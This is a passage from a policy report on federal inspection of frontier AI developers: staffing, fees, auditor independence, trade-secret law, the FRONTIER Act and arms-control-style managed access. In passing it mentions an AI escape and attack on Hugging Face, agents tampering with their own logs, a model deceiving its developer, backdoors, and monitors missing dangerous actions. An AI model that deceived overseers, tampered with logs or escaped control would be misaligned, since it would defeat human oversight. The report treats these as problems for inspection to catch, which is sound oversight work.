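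- **Outside researchers.** NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements alongside federal hiring. These could help develop tests, but a guest whom somebody else pays should not inspect a company.

The bank regulators' model fits best. If Congress let the agency pay its 32 experts $600,000 each, it would cost about $13 million a year more than paying them at the top of the general federal pay scale. That is less than 30% of the inspectorate's budget in the base case. Political support would be harder to secure than the money, because the experts would earn more than the president.

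Tech Force pays at most about $200,000, and it mostly attracts people too junior to have run a frontier training project. They could still help with forensics and build the agency's software. A more serious problem is that the program's private partners, which include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, have agreed to consider its alumni for jobs. This is fine for someone modernizing a benefits website, but an inspector deciding whether OpenAI's logs are complete would have a conflict of interest.

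Congress could also house the experts outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. An outside organization runs such a center under a long-term contract, so the center can hire and set pay more flexibly than an agency can. Its staff could test models and analyze compute records, but federal officials would still have to get the warrants and decide whether a company had broken the law.

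Khan expects that even with $100 million, a shortage of experts would limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power, because running a test takes far less compute than training a model. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government can't build this expertise in days or months, so it should start before it needs the expertise.

### Making the industry pay

Fees on an industry can pay for its inspectors, as they do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress requires the commission to recover nearly all of its budget, a little under $1 billion a year, from the companies it regulates. In recent years the annual fee for each operating reactor has been more than $5 million. The commission also charges roughly $300 for each hour it spends on a particular plant, including resident inspectors' time.

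If six AI developers shared the base case's $45 million equally, each would pay about $7.6 million a year. That is less than 0.04% of sales for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 1.5% for one with $500 million. A fee based on revenue or compute would be fairer to smaller developers. A revenue-based fee would also have to count spending on training, or a company with many chips and no products would pay almost nothing.

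The advantage of hourly charges is that a company with disorganized records would pay for the extra time needed to check them. But hourly charges would give companies a reason to complain about every additional day and would let a hostile official run up the bill. The agency could charge a flat annual fee for routine work and bill by the hour only when an inspection finds a serious violation.

An agency that charges fees can still depend on Congress for its budget. Congress sets the nuclear regulator's budget each year, and the fees mostly reimburse the Treasury. Bank regulators have more freedom because they can spend their income without an annual appropriation. An AI agency with that freedom could keep its inspectors through a budget fight, but Congress would lose one of its main ways to restrain the agency if it abused its powers.

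Because the industry is small, one or two companies might provide half of the agency's income if fees were based on revenue. An order that stopped one of them from selling its best model could then leave the agency short of money. The fees should therefore go into a reserve large enough to cover at least a year's budget.

### Government inspectors or licensed auditors?

Private auditors make the most sense when the government has too much work to do itself. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, relies on accredited private assessors because so many services need checking. Khan argues that this reason hardly applies to AI, where there are only about five frontier labs to inspect, and that government assessors could start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. The work could grow as developers release more models and use more of them internally, so Khan thinks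 a mixture of government and private assessors would be reasonable.

Sexton finds faults in both approaches. Government staff can use classified information more easily, but agencies can be slow and a president could misuse the agencies' authority over releases. Licensed auditors, the IVOs in several of the bills, might keep decisions further from the White House, but they might also give automatic approval to the companies that pay them.

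The best practical argument for using private firms is that they can pay higher salaries than the government, but they can't create more experts. If four firms each needed a group of people who had run large training projects, they would compete with one another, the government and the developers for the same few hundred people. A single federal team would use that talent more efficiently.

Government inspectors also have more legal power. A private auditor can't get an administrative warrant, and if a company stalls, the auditor's main recourse is to report it. That may be enough for routine checks of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but federal inspectors should lead unannounced visits to find undeclared training runs, with contractors working under them if necessary.

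### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, companies pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually good evidence that this can happen. It reports a two-year randomized experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, the Indian state where the same team also studied extra government inspections.

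Gujarat required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state licensed the auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, but they still reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit.

For about half the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives by assigning them at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

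Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Gujarat's regulator later began assigning auditors to plants at random.

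A law on AI auditors could copy all of this by having the agency choose an IVO for each developer from a list of licensed firms, requiring developers to pay into a common fund, and having the agency repeat part of each audit. This would go further than Anthropic's leaked draft, which rules out only payments that depend on the results. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report favorable results even without such payments, because they knew that an honest report could lose them the next year's contract.

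The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose who tests them. The White House accord has the same weakness as current testing.

The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect. Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment to work, but the United States might have only three or four qualified IVOs, and conflicts of interest could rule some of them out for a particular developer. An engineer can also check a smokestack reading by repeating it, whereas two experts could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

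Repeat checks would therefore work best on facts, such as whether a sample of compute records matches the cloud provider's logs or whether a test produces the reported score. They need not take many people. If IVOs made 24 audit visits a year and the agency fully repeated five, the repeats would take 5 × 8 × 15 / 210, or about three full-time posts. But even under a system of private auditors, the agency would need some of the same scarce experts to do that work.

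Auditors should probably not be allowed to do lucrative consulting for the companies they audit either. The Great American AI Act draft would have had CAISI write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, which Bullock considers one of its main advantages over the Illinois law. CAISI could update the rules as auditors found new ways to please their clients.

### Shares, jobs and the KPMG leak

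The people best qualified to inspect frontier AI developers will often own shares in one. Federal criminal law already bars officials from working on a matter that affects their finances, and bank examiners generally can't own stock in the banks they supervise. An AI inspector should have to sell all shares in frontier developers, not just those in the company they are inspecting.

It would not be enough for inspectors to recuse themselves from inspecting companies whose stock they own, because the developers compete so closely. Suppose an inspector owns $2 million of one developer's stock and is inspecting another. If a harsh finding delays the inspected company's next model and the inspector's stock rises 1% as a result, the inspector gains $20,000. Even if the inspector is honest, the inspected company will cite this conflict of interest in court.

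Selling shares can be difficult if they are in a private company or have not yet vested. Congress could let recruits sell to an approved buyer before they start and defer the tax, as some officials who have to sell assets already can. The government would still lose some candidates who are waiting for a public offering.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to control than those over shares, because inspectors can sell their stock on the first day but may still want to work in AI later. Khan calls a revolving door nearly unavoidable and notes that OpenAI's blueprint recommends hiring from industry but doesn't specify recusal rules or cooling-off periods.

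An inspector who leaves to work for an inspected company can take confidential information along, as happened in the audit industry. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Each year the board examines a selection of a firm's audits. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in these inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the board's inspection staff. He took confidential documents with him and soon told his new superiors which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect.

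Cynthia Holder, another board employee, passed information to Sweet and then joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, still at the board and hoping for a job at KPMG, leaked later inspection plans. With these lists, KPMG staff could review the audits due for inspection and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The leaks ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had been tipped off reported them. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly because its auditors had also cheated on training exams.

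A list of surprise visits to AI developers would be at least as valuable. The agency could keep the schedule on a system that records everyone who looks at it and shows the team each visit only the day before. Inspectors should have to report any contact with a developer about a job at once and stop working on that company. A criminal ban on advance notice, like the one for mine inspections, would also help, because prosecutors in the KPMG case relied on general fraud and conspiracy laws, and a federal appeals court has since made it harder to treat an agency's confidential plans as property under the fraud laws.

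AI inspectors could face a cooling-off period modeled on the one for bank examiners. A senior examiner who has spent at least two of their last 12 months in charge of a particular bank's supervision can't take a job there for a year. That still leaves thousands of other banks, but an AI inspector who had visited all six developers would be shut out of most of the industry, and many engineers would refuse the job on those terms.

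The agency could soften this by assigning each inspector to only two or three companies, so that they could still go to work for the others. It could also keep paying people during the cooling-off period. If 16 of the 32 experts left each year and each received another year's salary at $600,000, this would cost about $10 million a year. That is a substantial amount for a small agency, but probably worth paying to keep companies from learning about inspections in advance.

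### Letting AI do some of the reading

Inspectors will need AI tools because there is too much to read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 long transcripts. Reading them would take one person 2,600 hours, assuming two hours each. In the estimate above, the eight inspectors on one visit have 960 hours between them for all their work, including preparation.

A model could search all the transcripts for those in which an agent seemed to tamper with its logs. It could compare millions of job records with cloud invoices, check interview notes against access logs, or list every internal model that appears in the code but not in the company's declaration. Even ordinary test results take a lot of reading. IFP notes that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see, for example, whether it solved a problem properly or by brute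 force.

The best AI model for reading the evidence might be made by the company under inspection. Using it through the company's normal service would be a mistake, because the company could see from the questions what the inspectors suspected. The company could also have trained the model, deliberately or not, to judge the company's conduct leniently. And inspectors investigating whether a model had deceived its developer could hardly rely on that same model to read the evidence.

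If the agency used a competitor's model, the inspected company would not want its records on a rival's servers and would question any unfavorable result. The agency could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, and some of the strongest come from China, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed this year. NIST says the center's tasks include looking for backdoors in such systems.

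A more practical arrangement would be for several developers to install their models on government computers with no outside connection. Inspectors would never use a developer's model to check that developer's own records, and they would check important material with models from two different companies. If each model missed 10% of the false records and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the errors probably wouldn't be independent and the real figure would be higher.

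The agency can measure a tool's reliability by planting false records in a copy of the data. If it plants 50 and the tool finds 45, the tool's detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The planted records have to resemble what a dishonest company or model would actually write, which is difficult before anyone has caught a dishonest company or model.

A person should check every record the agency uses against a company, and inspectors should also read a random sample of the transcripts the tool did not flag. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain problems.

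## How does the law protect trade secrets that inspectors see?

Federal law would punish an inspector who leaked an AI developer's secrets, and it would usually let the company stop an agency from publishing them. It offers much less protection for secrets that inspectors carry away in their memory or that hackers steal from a government database. Protection also depends on who inspects, because the main criminal law on leaks covers federal employees but not private auditors.

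### What a developer could lose

In law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It remains a trade secret when a company shows it to an inspector who has to keep it confidential. If it becomes public, it loses that status, and a court can't make it secret again.

| Secret | How it could get out | What the company would lose |
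|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies the file | The whole model, at once, until a better one replaces it |
| Training methods | An inspector remembers an idea | Its lead, once a rival tries the idea |
| Data mixture | Someone notes down a page of percentages | The benefit of many expensive experiments |
| Research results | An engineer mentions what failed | The time a rival would have wasted on the same failure |
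| Plans | Someone passes on a date or a chip count | The surprise, which ends with the announcement anyway |

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Nobody can memorize a file that large, so a company can address most of the risk from inspectors by controlling copying.

Training methods are harder to protect. An engineer might explain in one sentence that a certain kind of data works much better late in a training run than early. The inspector can't give back that knowledge, and if they join a competitor two years later, they may not remember where the idea came from. Rivals are also free to discover the same thing themselves. If one of them changed its training method two months after an inspection, the inspected company would struggle to prove that an inspector was the source.

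### Punishing a leak

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn on the job, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. It covers trade secrets as well as other information about a company's processes, operations and finances. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal, though prosecutors rarely bring such cases.

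The act has three gaps that matter for AI. It punishes disclosing a secret but not using one without disclosing it. Its wording covers current federal employees, so it may not apply to an inspector who discloses a secret after leaving the government. It also generally does not cover private auditors.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 partly fills these gaps, because it applies to anyone who steals a trade secret. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which would be difficult if a former inspector only mentioned a useful idea to new colleagues. Since 2016, companies have also been able to sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court.

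An AI law could borrow a better rule from the food and drug laws, which forbid any person to reveal a trade secret learned in a factory inspection or use it to their own advantage. It could also copy a clause from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals. Under that clause, Environmental Protection Agency contractors who disclose confidential data face the same penalties as federal employees.

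Without such a clause, the bills before Congress would protect trade secrets unequally. The Trade Secrets Act would presumably apply to SAFE's government evaluators from their first day. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, the licensed private auditors (IVOs) would be bound mainly by their contracts and license rules.

Employees who talk to inspectors need protection too. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who answers questions during a routine visit, when nobody suspects a violation, might not qualify.

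### Keeping inspection files from the public

Once a federal agency has a document, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company.

The Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual stores received from the food stamp program. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and the Court dropped that requirement. Under the ruling, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether that promise is required, so an AI law should include one.

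The exemption is weaker for information that inspectors produce themselves. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks, because the Fed had created that information rather than obtained it from the borrowers. An agency's own test scores for an unreleased model might fall outside Exemption 4 for the same reason, even though a competitor would learn a lot from them. FOIA has other exemptions for internal deliberations and law enforcement files, but they would cover only some of these records.

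FOIA's exemptions also allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a defense agency from releasing reports about the company's workforce. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue. But a company can use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to review the agency's decision, and argue that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release. Since 1987, an executive order has required agencies to warn companies before releasing information that might be confidential, so that the companies have time to object.

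These lawsuits work when an official tells the company about a plan to publish something, but not against a leak or a hack, which the company discovers afterward.

### The secrecy of bank examinations

Bank examinations have stronger protection. FOIA's Exemption 8 lets regulators withhold the reports they prepare when they examine a financial institution, including their conclusions. The Federal Reserve treats its examination reports as its own property, so even the bank can't publish them without permission. Banks can also show privileged legal documents to their regulators without losing the right to keep them from anyone else. Congress could give AI developers the same protection, which would remove one of their better reasons for keeping a lawyer's report on an incident from inspectors.

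Even these rules don't prevent every leak. In 2014, an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential documents to a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs. Both men later pleaded guilty to theft, and the Fed fined Goldman $36.3 million. An AI developer would gain more from a rival's inspection report than Goldman did from those documents, and would probably need to read it only once.

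Secrecy also has a downside for the public. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could not know about the bank's many open findings, though publishing them might have started the run on the bank sooner. AI developers have no depositors who could panic, so Congress has less reason to keep an AI inspector's conclusions secret after the company has fixed the problem.

### Could Congress put research off limits?

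The law on drug inspections (21 U.S.C. 374) lets inspectors examine records, processes and controls at factories that make prescription drugs, but it excludes most financial, sales, pricing and personnel data. Inspectors also cannot examine research data under this law, except data on new drugs and certain other products that companies already have to report or make available under other rules.

Barring inspectors from research and financial data works fairly well for a drug factory. Research on a pill is largely over by the time it is in production, and inspectors mainly need to know whether the factory makes it properly. At an AI developer, the training run is both the research and the production. The main model behind the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype, so a plain ban on inspecting research data would have put it off limits to inspectors. Copying the ban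 on financial data would do almost as much damage, because inspectors need cloud invoices to check a company's account of its compute.

The exception in the drug law is a better model than the ban. A company can study a compound in test tubes with little federal attention, but it must file its research with the FDA before giving the drug to people. An AI law could exempt early research from inspection until a training run passed a set size, staff began to rely on the model for ordinary work, or the model got access to outside networks. Inspectors would miss some small experiments that shape what a company builds next, but those are among the hardest things to find anyway and the most valuable to a competitor.

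Developers would still argue about the boundary, as some lawyers already do about the research exemption in the European Union's AI Act. They would have less to argue about if the law defined the boundary by compute, users and network access instead of using the word "research".

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and said the data had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. It objected to a law that let the agency publish some of the data and use it when judging competitors' products.

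The answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before October 1972**, the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and the government owed nothing.
- **From 1972 to 1978**, the law explicitly protected data that a company marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, the law spelled out how the agency could use and disclose new data. A company that applied for a pesticide registration anyway had accepted those terms.

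An AI law should therefore specify from the start what the agency will publish. If Congress stated that the agency would publish the results of certain safety tests, developers would have weaker grounds for a compensation claim later. If Congress promised complete secrecy and then allowed disclosure after an accident, the government might owe a company the value of its secret, which could be billions of dollars. A court would normally award the company money rather than block the disclosure.

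Even clear terms might not fully protect the government. The Court treated a pesticide registration as a benefit Monsanto received in exchange for its data. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it said that selling produce is not a special benefit the government can grant in exchange for giving up a constitutional right. Developers now train and sell models without permission, so they could argue that a new license only returns a freedom they already had. In 2002 the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, which suggests that a health rationale is not necessarily enough to justify disclosure.

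These cases are about publishing or using a secret, so an inspector who reads a training log and tells nobody has probably not taken anything. The company might instead argue that the visit itself takes its property, because the company can no longer decide who enters its building.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a California rule was a taking of property, for which the state owed farms compensation, because it let union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. The government may require access as a condition of a permit, license or registration if the access is related to the risk and proportionate to it. Reasonable searches, such as those under a valid warrant, are not takings either.

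A few unannounced visits a year should pass that test easily. A resident inspector with a permanent office is a harder case, because the Court has long treated permanent occupation of even a small space as a taking. Nuclear plant operators accept such an office as a condition of their licenses, so Congress would be wise to create at least a registration system for AI developers with the same condition.

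*Cedar Point* might also apply to private auditors, because the union organizers in that case were private citizens too. A developer that chose and hired its own IVO would have little ground to object to its entry. A developer would have a somewhat better argument if the government assigned the auditors, as Gujarat did in its factory pollution experiment, though the registration condition should overcome that argument.

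### What the FRONTIER Act promises

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in the House in July, would require two kinds of outside check, with different rules on secrets. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough.

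In the annual audit, the developer could restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and make the auditor work on its premises. That would make it harder to carry secrets away, but the auditor would still have to write a detailed report explaining every material departure from the framework, perhaps without notes. The bill does not require these restrictions to be reasonable or list them among the things the report must contain, so a reader might never learn that the auditor worked from memory.

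The rules for IVOs are better than those for the annual audit. A very large developer's security measures would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access. The annual audit could have the same two rules.

The bill is less clear about how much of the annual audit the government would see. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary of Commerce a redacted copy of the report, and another gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to a redacted version on request. But a general clause requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form, and the developer has to publish the audit report. A developer would naturally rely on the first two clauses. The bill is clear about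 IVO assessments, because the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

The FOIA clause also has a gap. It exempts IVO reports and their supporting materials from disclosure, but not the documents that developers file under the bill's other main part. Those include incident reports, unredacted copies of published documents, and summaries, usually quarterly, of risks from models that staff use internally. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to the incident reports and summaries to people who need to know, but the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold them from a FOIA requester. The sponsors could have copied California's SB 53, which exempts similar reports from the state's public records law.

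Even the exemption for IVO reports may need a small correction. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new law that exempts records from disclosure to cite the specific FOIA paragraph that covers such laws. The bill cites only FOIA as a whole. A court would probably understand what Congress meant, but Congress could avoid a dispute by adding the paragraph number.

IVOs would also have to keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. These records would help if someone later questioned a report, but they would also leave a few private firms with archives of the industry's secrets. The bill would make subcontractors follow the same confidentiality rules as the IVO that hires them. It would give IVOs immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, but not from lawsuits over a leak of the developer's secrets.

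### Sharing with state attorneys general

Under FRONTIER, a state's attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risks, as well as IVO reports. The bill is inconsistent about which version of the IVO reports attorneys general would receive. One clause has developers send them a redacted copy, while another lets them receive the reports that IVOs submit, with no mention of redactions.

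The Great American AI Act draft went further. It would have let attorneys general opt in to receive "all non-public information" from its provisions on transparency, auditing and verification, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from Trahan's office. The sponsors wanted several enforcers so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". That is a serious argument, because a state could still go to court if a president's appointees ignored an alarming report about a friendly company.

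But each extra copy is another chance of a leak. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover state employees, and federal FOIA exemptions do not bind state offices, which have public records laws of their own. Most of those laws protect trade secrets in some form, but they differ in the details, and FRONTIER does not override them. Suppose 20 states opted in and each office had a 3% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

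1 − (1 − 0.03)^20 ≈ 46%

These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly small risks add up. Congress could reduce the risk by sending states a short notice of each serious finding and letting state lawyers read the full report at a federal office. It could also extend the federal penalties for leaks to state staff who read the report.

FRONTIER leaves much of this to the Under Secretary, who could write rules on sending reports to the states securely but would not have to. The bill does require rules, within 180 days, on processing sensitive information from IVO assessments and protecting trade secrets. Developers would not know how well their trade secrets would be protected until after the bill became law.

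Less is public about confidentiality under the other two bills. In announcing the SAFE outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised more transparency and due process for companies but did not mention trade secrets. Confidentiality is especially important for SAFE because government evaluators working inside companies would see more than an auditor who visits twice a year.

### Breaches and thefts

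Even a good secrecy law can't protect information stored on a poorly secured computer. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a database run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under a federal program to prevent terrorist attacks, chemical plants had used it to submit lists of dangerous chemicals, assessments of their own weaknesses and plans for fixing them. Federal law gave such documents their own category of protection.

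The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, days after CISA issued an emergency directive about flaws in those devices. The files were encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that the intruder took any data. But it could not rule out unauthorized access, and it warned the companies in June. Congress had let the chemical program lapse the previous July, so by the time of the intrusion the government had kept a list of plants' weaknesses for six months without the authority to run the program.

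Other agencies have lost business secrets. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' earnings reports before publication. Traders used them to make at least $4.1 million. An AI agency's files might be more tempting to hackers, because foreign intelligence services could use them as well as traders.

Companies also lose secrets to their own employees. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did most of this between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google did not discover the uploads until the end of 2023. A jury convicted him in January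 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

Ding had legitimate daily access for months, while an inspector on a routine visit might have three weeks. But his method needed no special skill, and an inspector with a laptop could use it too. That is a good reason to let developers control how inspectors copy material, as long as the inspectors can still keep the evidence they need.

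Another invented example helps to compare the risks. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a training method and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39.4%

If 20 inspectors also learn the method and are just as likely to leak it, the figure rises to 40.0%. If the agency then stores a description in a database with a 3% chance of a breach, it rises to 41.8%. In this example, the database adds about three times as much risk as the inspectors do. A breach could also expose every developer's secrets at once, which no single employee could do. Inspectors would account for a larger share of the risk if only ten employees knew a secret, so they should need a specific reason to ask about a secret that closely held.

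The agency could protect companies best by keeping little of the material inspectors collect. It could delete material on a fixed schedule and return or destroy everything if its legal authority lapsed. Inspectors could also settle many questions without taking the underlying secrets away, if the company and the agency prepared in advance.

### When secrecy hides a safety problem

Developers can reasonably argue that inspections increase the risk of their trade secrets leaking. An inspector may visit several rivals in a year, and the most qualified inspectors are also the people a rival would most like to hire. A leak would harm the company, and possibly national security if it reached a foreign government. Punishing the leaker with a fine or a short prison sentence would not undo that harm.

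The opposing argument is that companies decide for themselves what counts as a secret and can apply the label to merely embarrassing information. In a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored FRONTIER, called the July escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In its September letter to Senate leaders, ARI complained that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments.

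A breach at OpenAI gives some support to this view. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked. Executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, and outsiders learned of the breach from the New York Times more than a year later. OpenAI judged that the hacker had no link to a foreign government and had taken no customer data, but nobody outside the company could check whether that was right.

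Companies can claim confidentiality routinely, as they have in chemical regulation. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that about 95% of notices about new chemicals contained information the companies claimed was confidential. Regulators had to challenge the claims one at a time and did not have enough staff to do so. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most claims when they made them and regulators to review a share of the claims promptly. It also made most claims expire after 10 years unless the company renewed them.

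FRONTIER has a milder version of this. A developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal officials or participating attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in an IVO report. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report in private. The bill sets no explicit consequence for a redaction that is too broad, but a developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

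The bill has no such review for the documents that all large developers publish, including their safety frameworks and annual audits. A developer could redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from these documents, as well as its trade secrets. Sometimes it should, because a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone get around it. But a company could also use this provision to black out the part of an audit that explained why a safeguard had failed.

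Under the chemical law, companies generally can't keep health and safety studies secret, but they can protect details that reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. An AI law could similarly require a developer to disclose that its monitoring missed 30% of the dangerous actions in a test, while letting it withhold the test questions and the design of the monitor. The chemical law's 10-year limit on secrecy would be much too long for AI, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. An AI law could set a shorter limit and let a company explain why it needs to keep something secret for longer.

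## Can inspectors check claims without carrying secrets away?

Inspectors can often confirm a specific claim without learning the secrets behind it. International inspectors do this at chemical plants by asking narrow questions while equipment stays covered, and encrypted hardware now makes something similar possible for AI models. But these methods only work on what the company shows inspectors, who can't use them to find a computer the company didn't disclose.

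### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors, because some ingredients of nerve gas also go into products such as insecticides. A member country that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site there. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors enter the country. It can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site, but within 12 hours of their arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave.

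Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host clear away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

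Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention should also start with the least intrusive method and keep no irrelevant information. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex covers how they store and share what they learn. The annex is as binding as the treaty itself, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and they can see confidential data only if they need it for their work, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

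Tucker (2002) notes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no country had requested a challenge inspection by mid-2002, five years after the treaty took effect. The early evidence on protecting secrets therefore comes from practice runs and routine inspections. British officials who ran practice inspections at government sites concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access, and found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful.

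A practice inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, was less reassuring. One team member, a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant, was assigned to collect as many useful secrets as he could. By looking around and reading plant records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. But he had two and a half days to spy, no inspection work to do and less supervision than his colleagues, so OTA thought this might be a worst case.

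Real inspections seem to have gone better. Brock (2000) told Congress in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* that the first seven US companies to host them believed they had protected their confidential information. One company moved unrelated barrels to a storage room, another covered the labels on its pipes, and a third checked that its control-room screens showed nothing sensitive before the inspectors came in. Some wrote summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much. The companies reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000, although they did not all count the same things.

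These companies could report only the losses they had noticed. An AI developer would also have more reason to worry than most chemical plant operators. Chemical inspectors can settle some questions by taking a sample from a pipe, but AI inspectors would rely mainly on records, which were part of how Monsanto's secrets got out.

### Shorter notice at nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors can get in faster. Many countries have signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to their nuclear activities. Inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours to see another part of a site they are already visiting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). They can give even less in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional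 Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

The IAEA must arrange managed access if a country asks for it, according to NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021). The agency's record on secrecy looks good. OTA reported that, as of 1993, no country or plant operator had complained that the agency had compromised a trade secret. However, a company that lost one might never have traced the leak.

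Nuclear inspectors can give a day's notice and still swab surfaces for traces of material, which are hard to remove. A deleted log entry may leave no trace, so an agency inspecting an AI developer could safely give a day's notice only if the developer's logs were already tamper-evident.

### Managed access at an AI developer

Most of these practices have a fairly obvious equivalent at an AI company.

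| Arms-control practice | At an AI developer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
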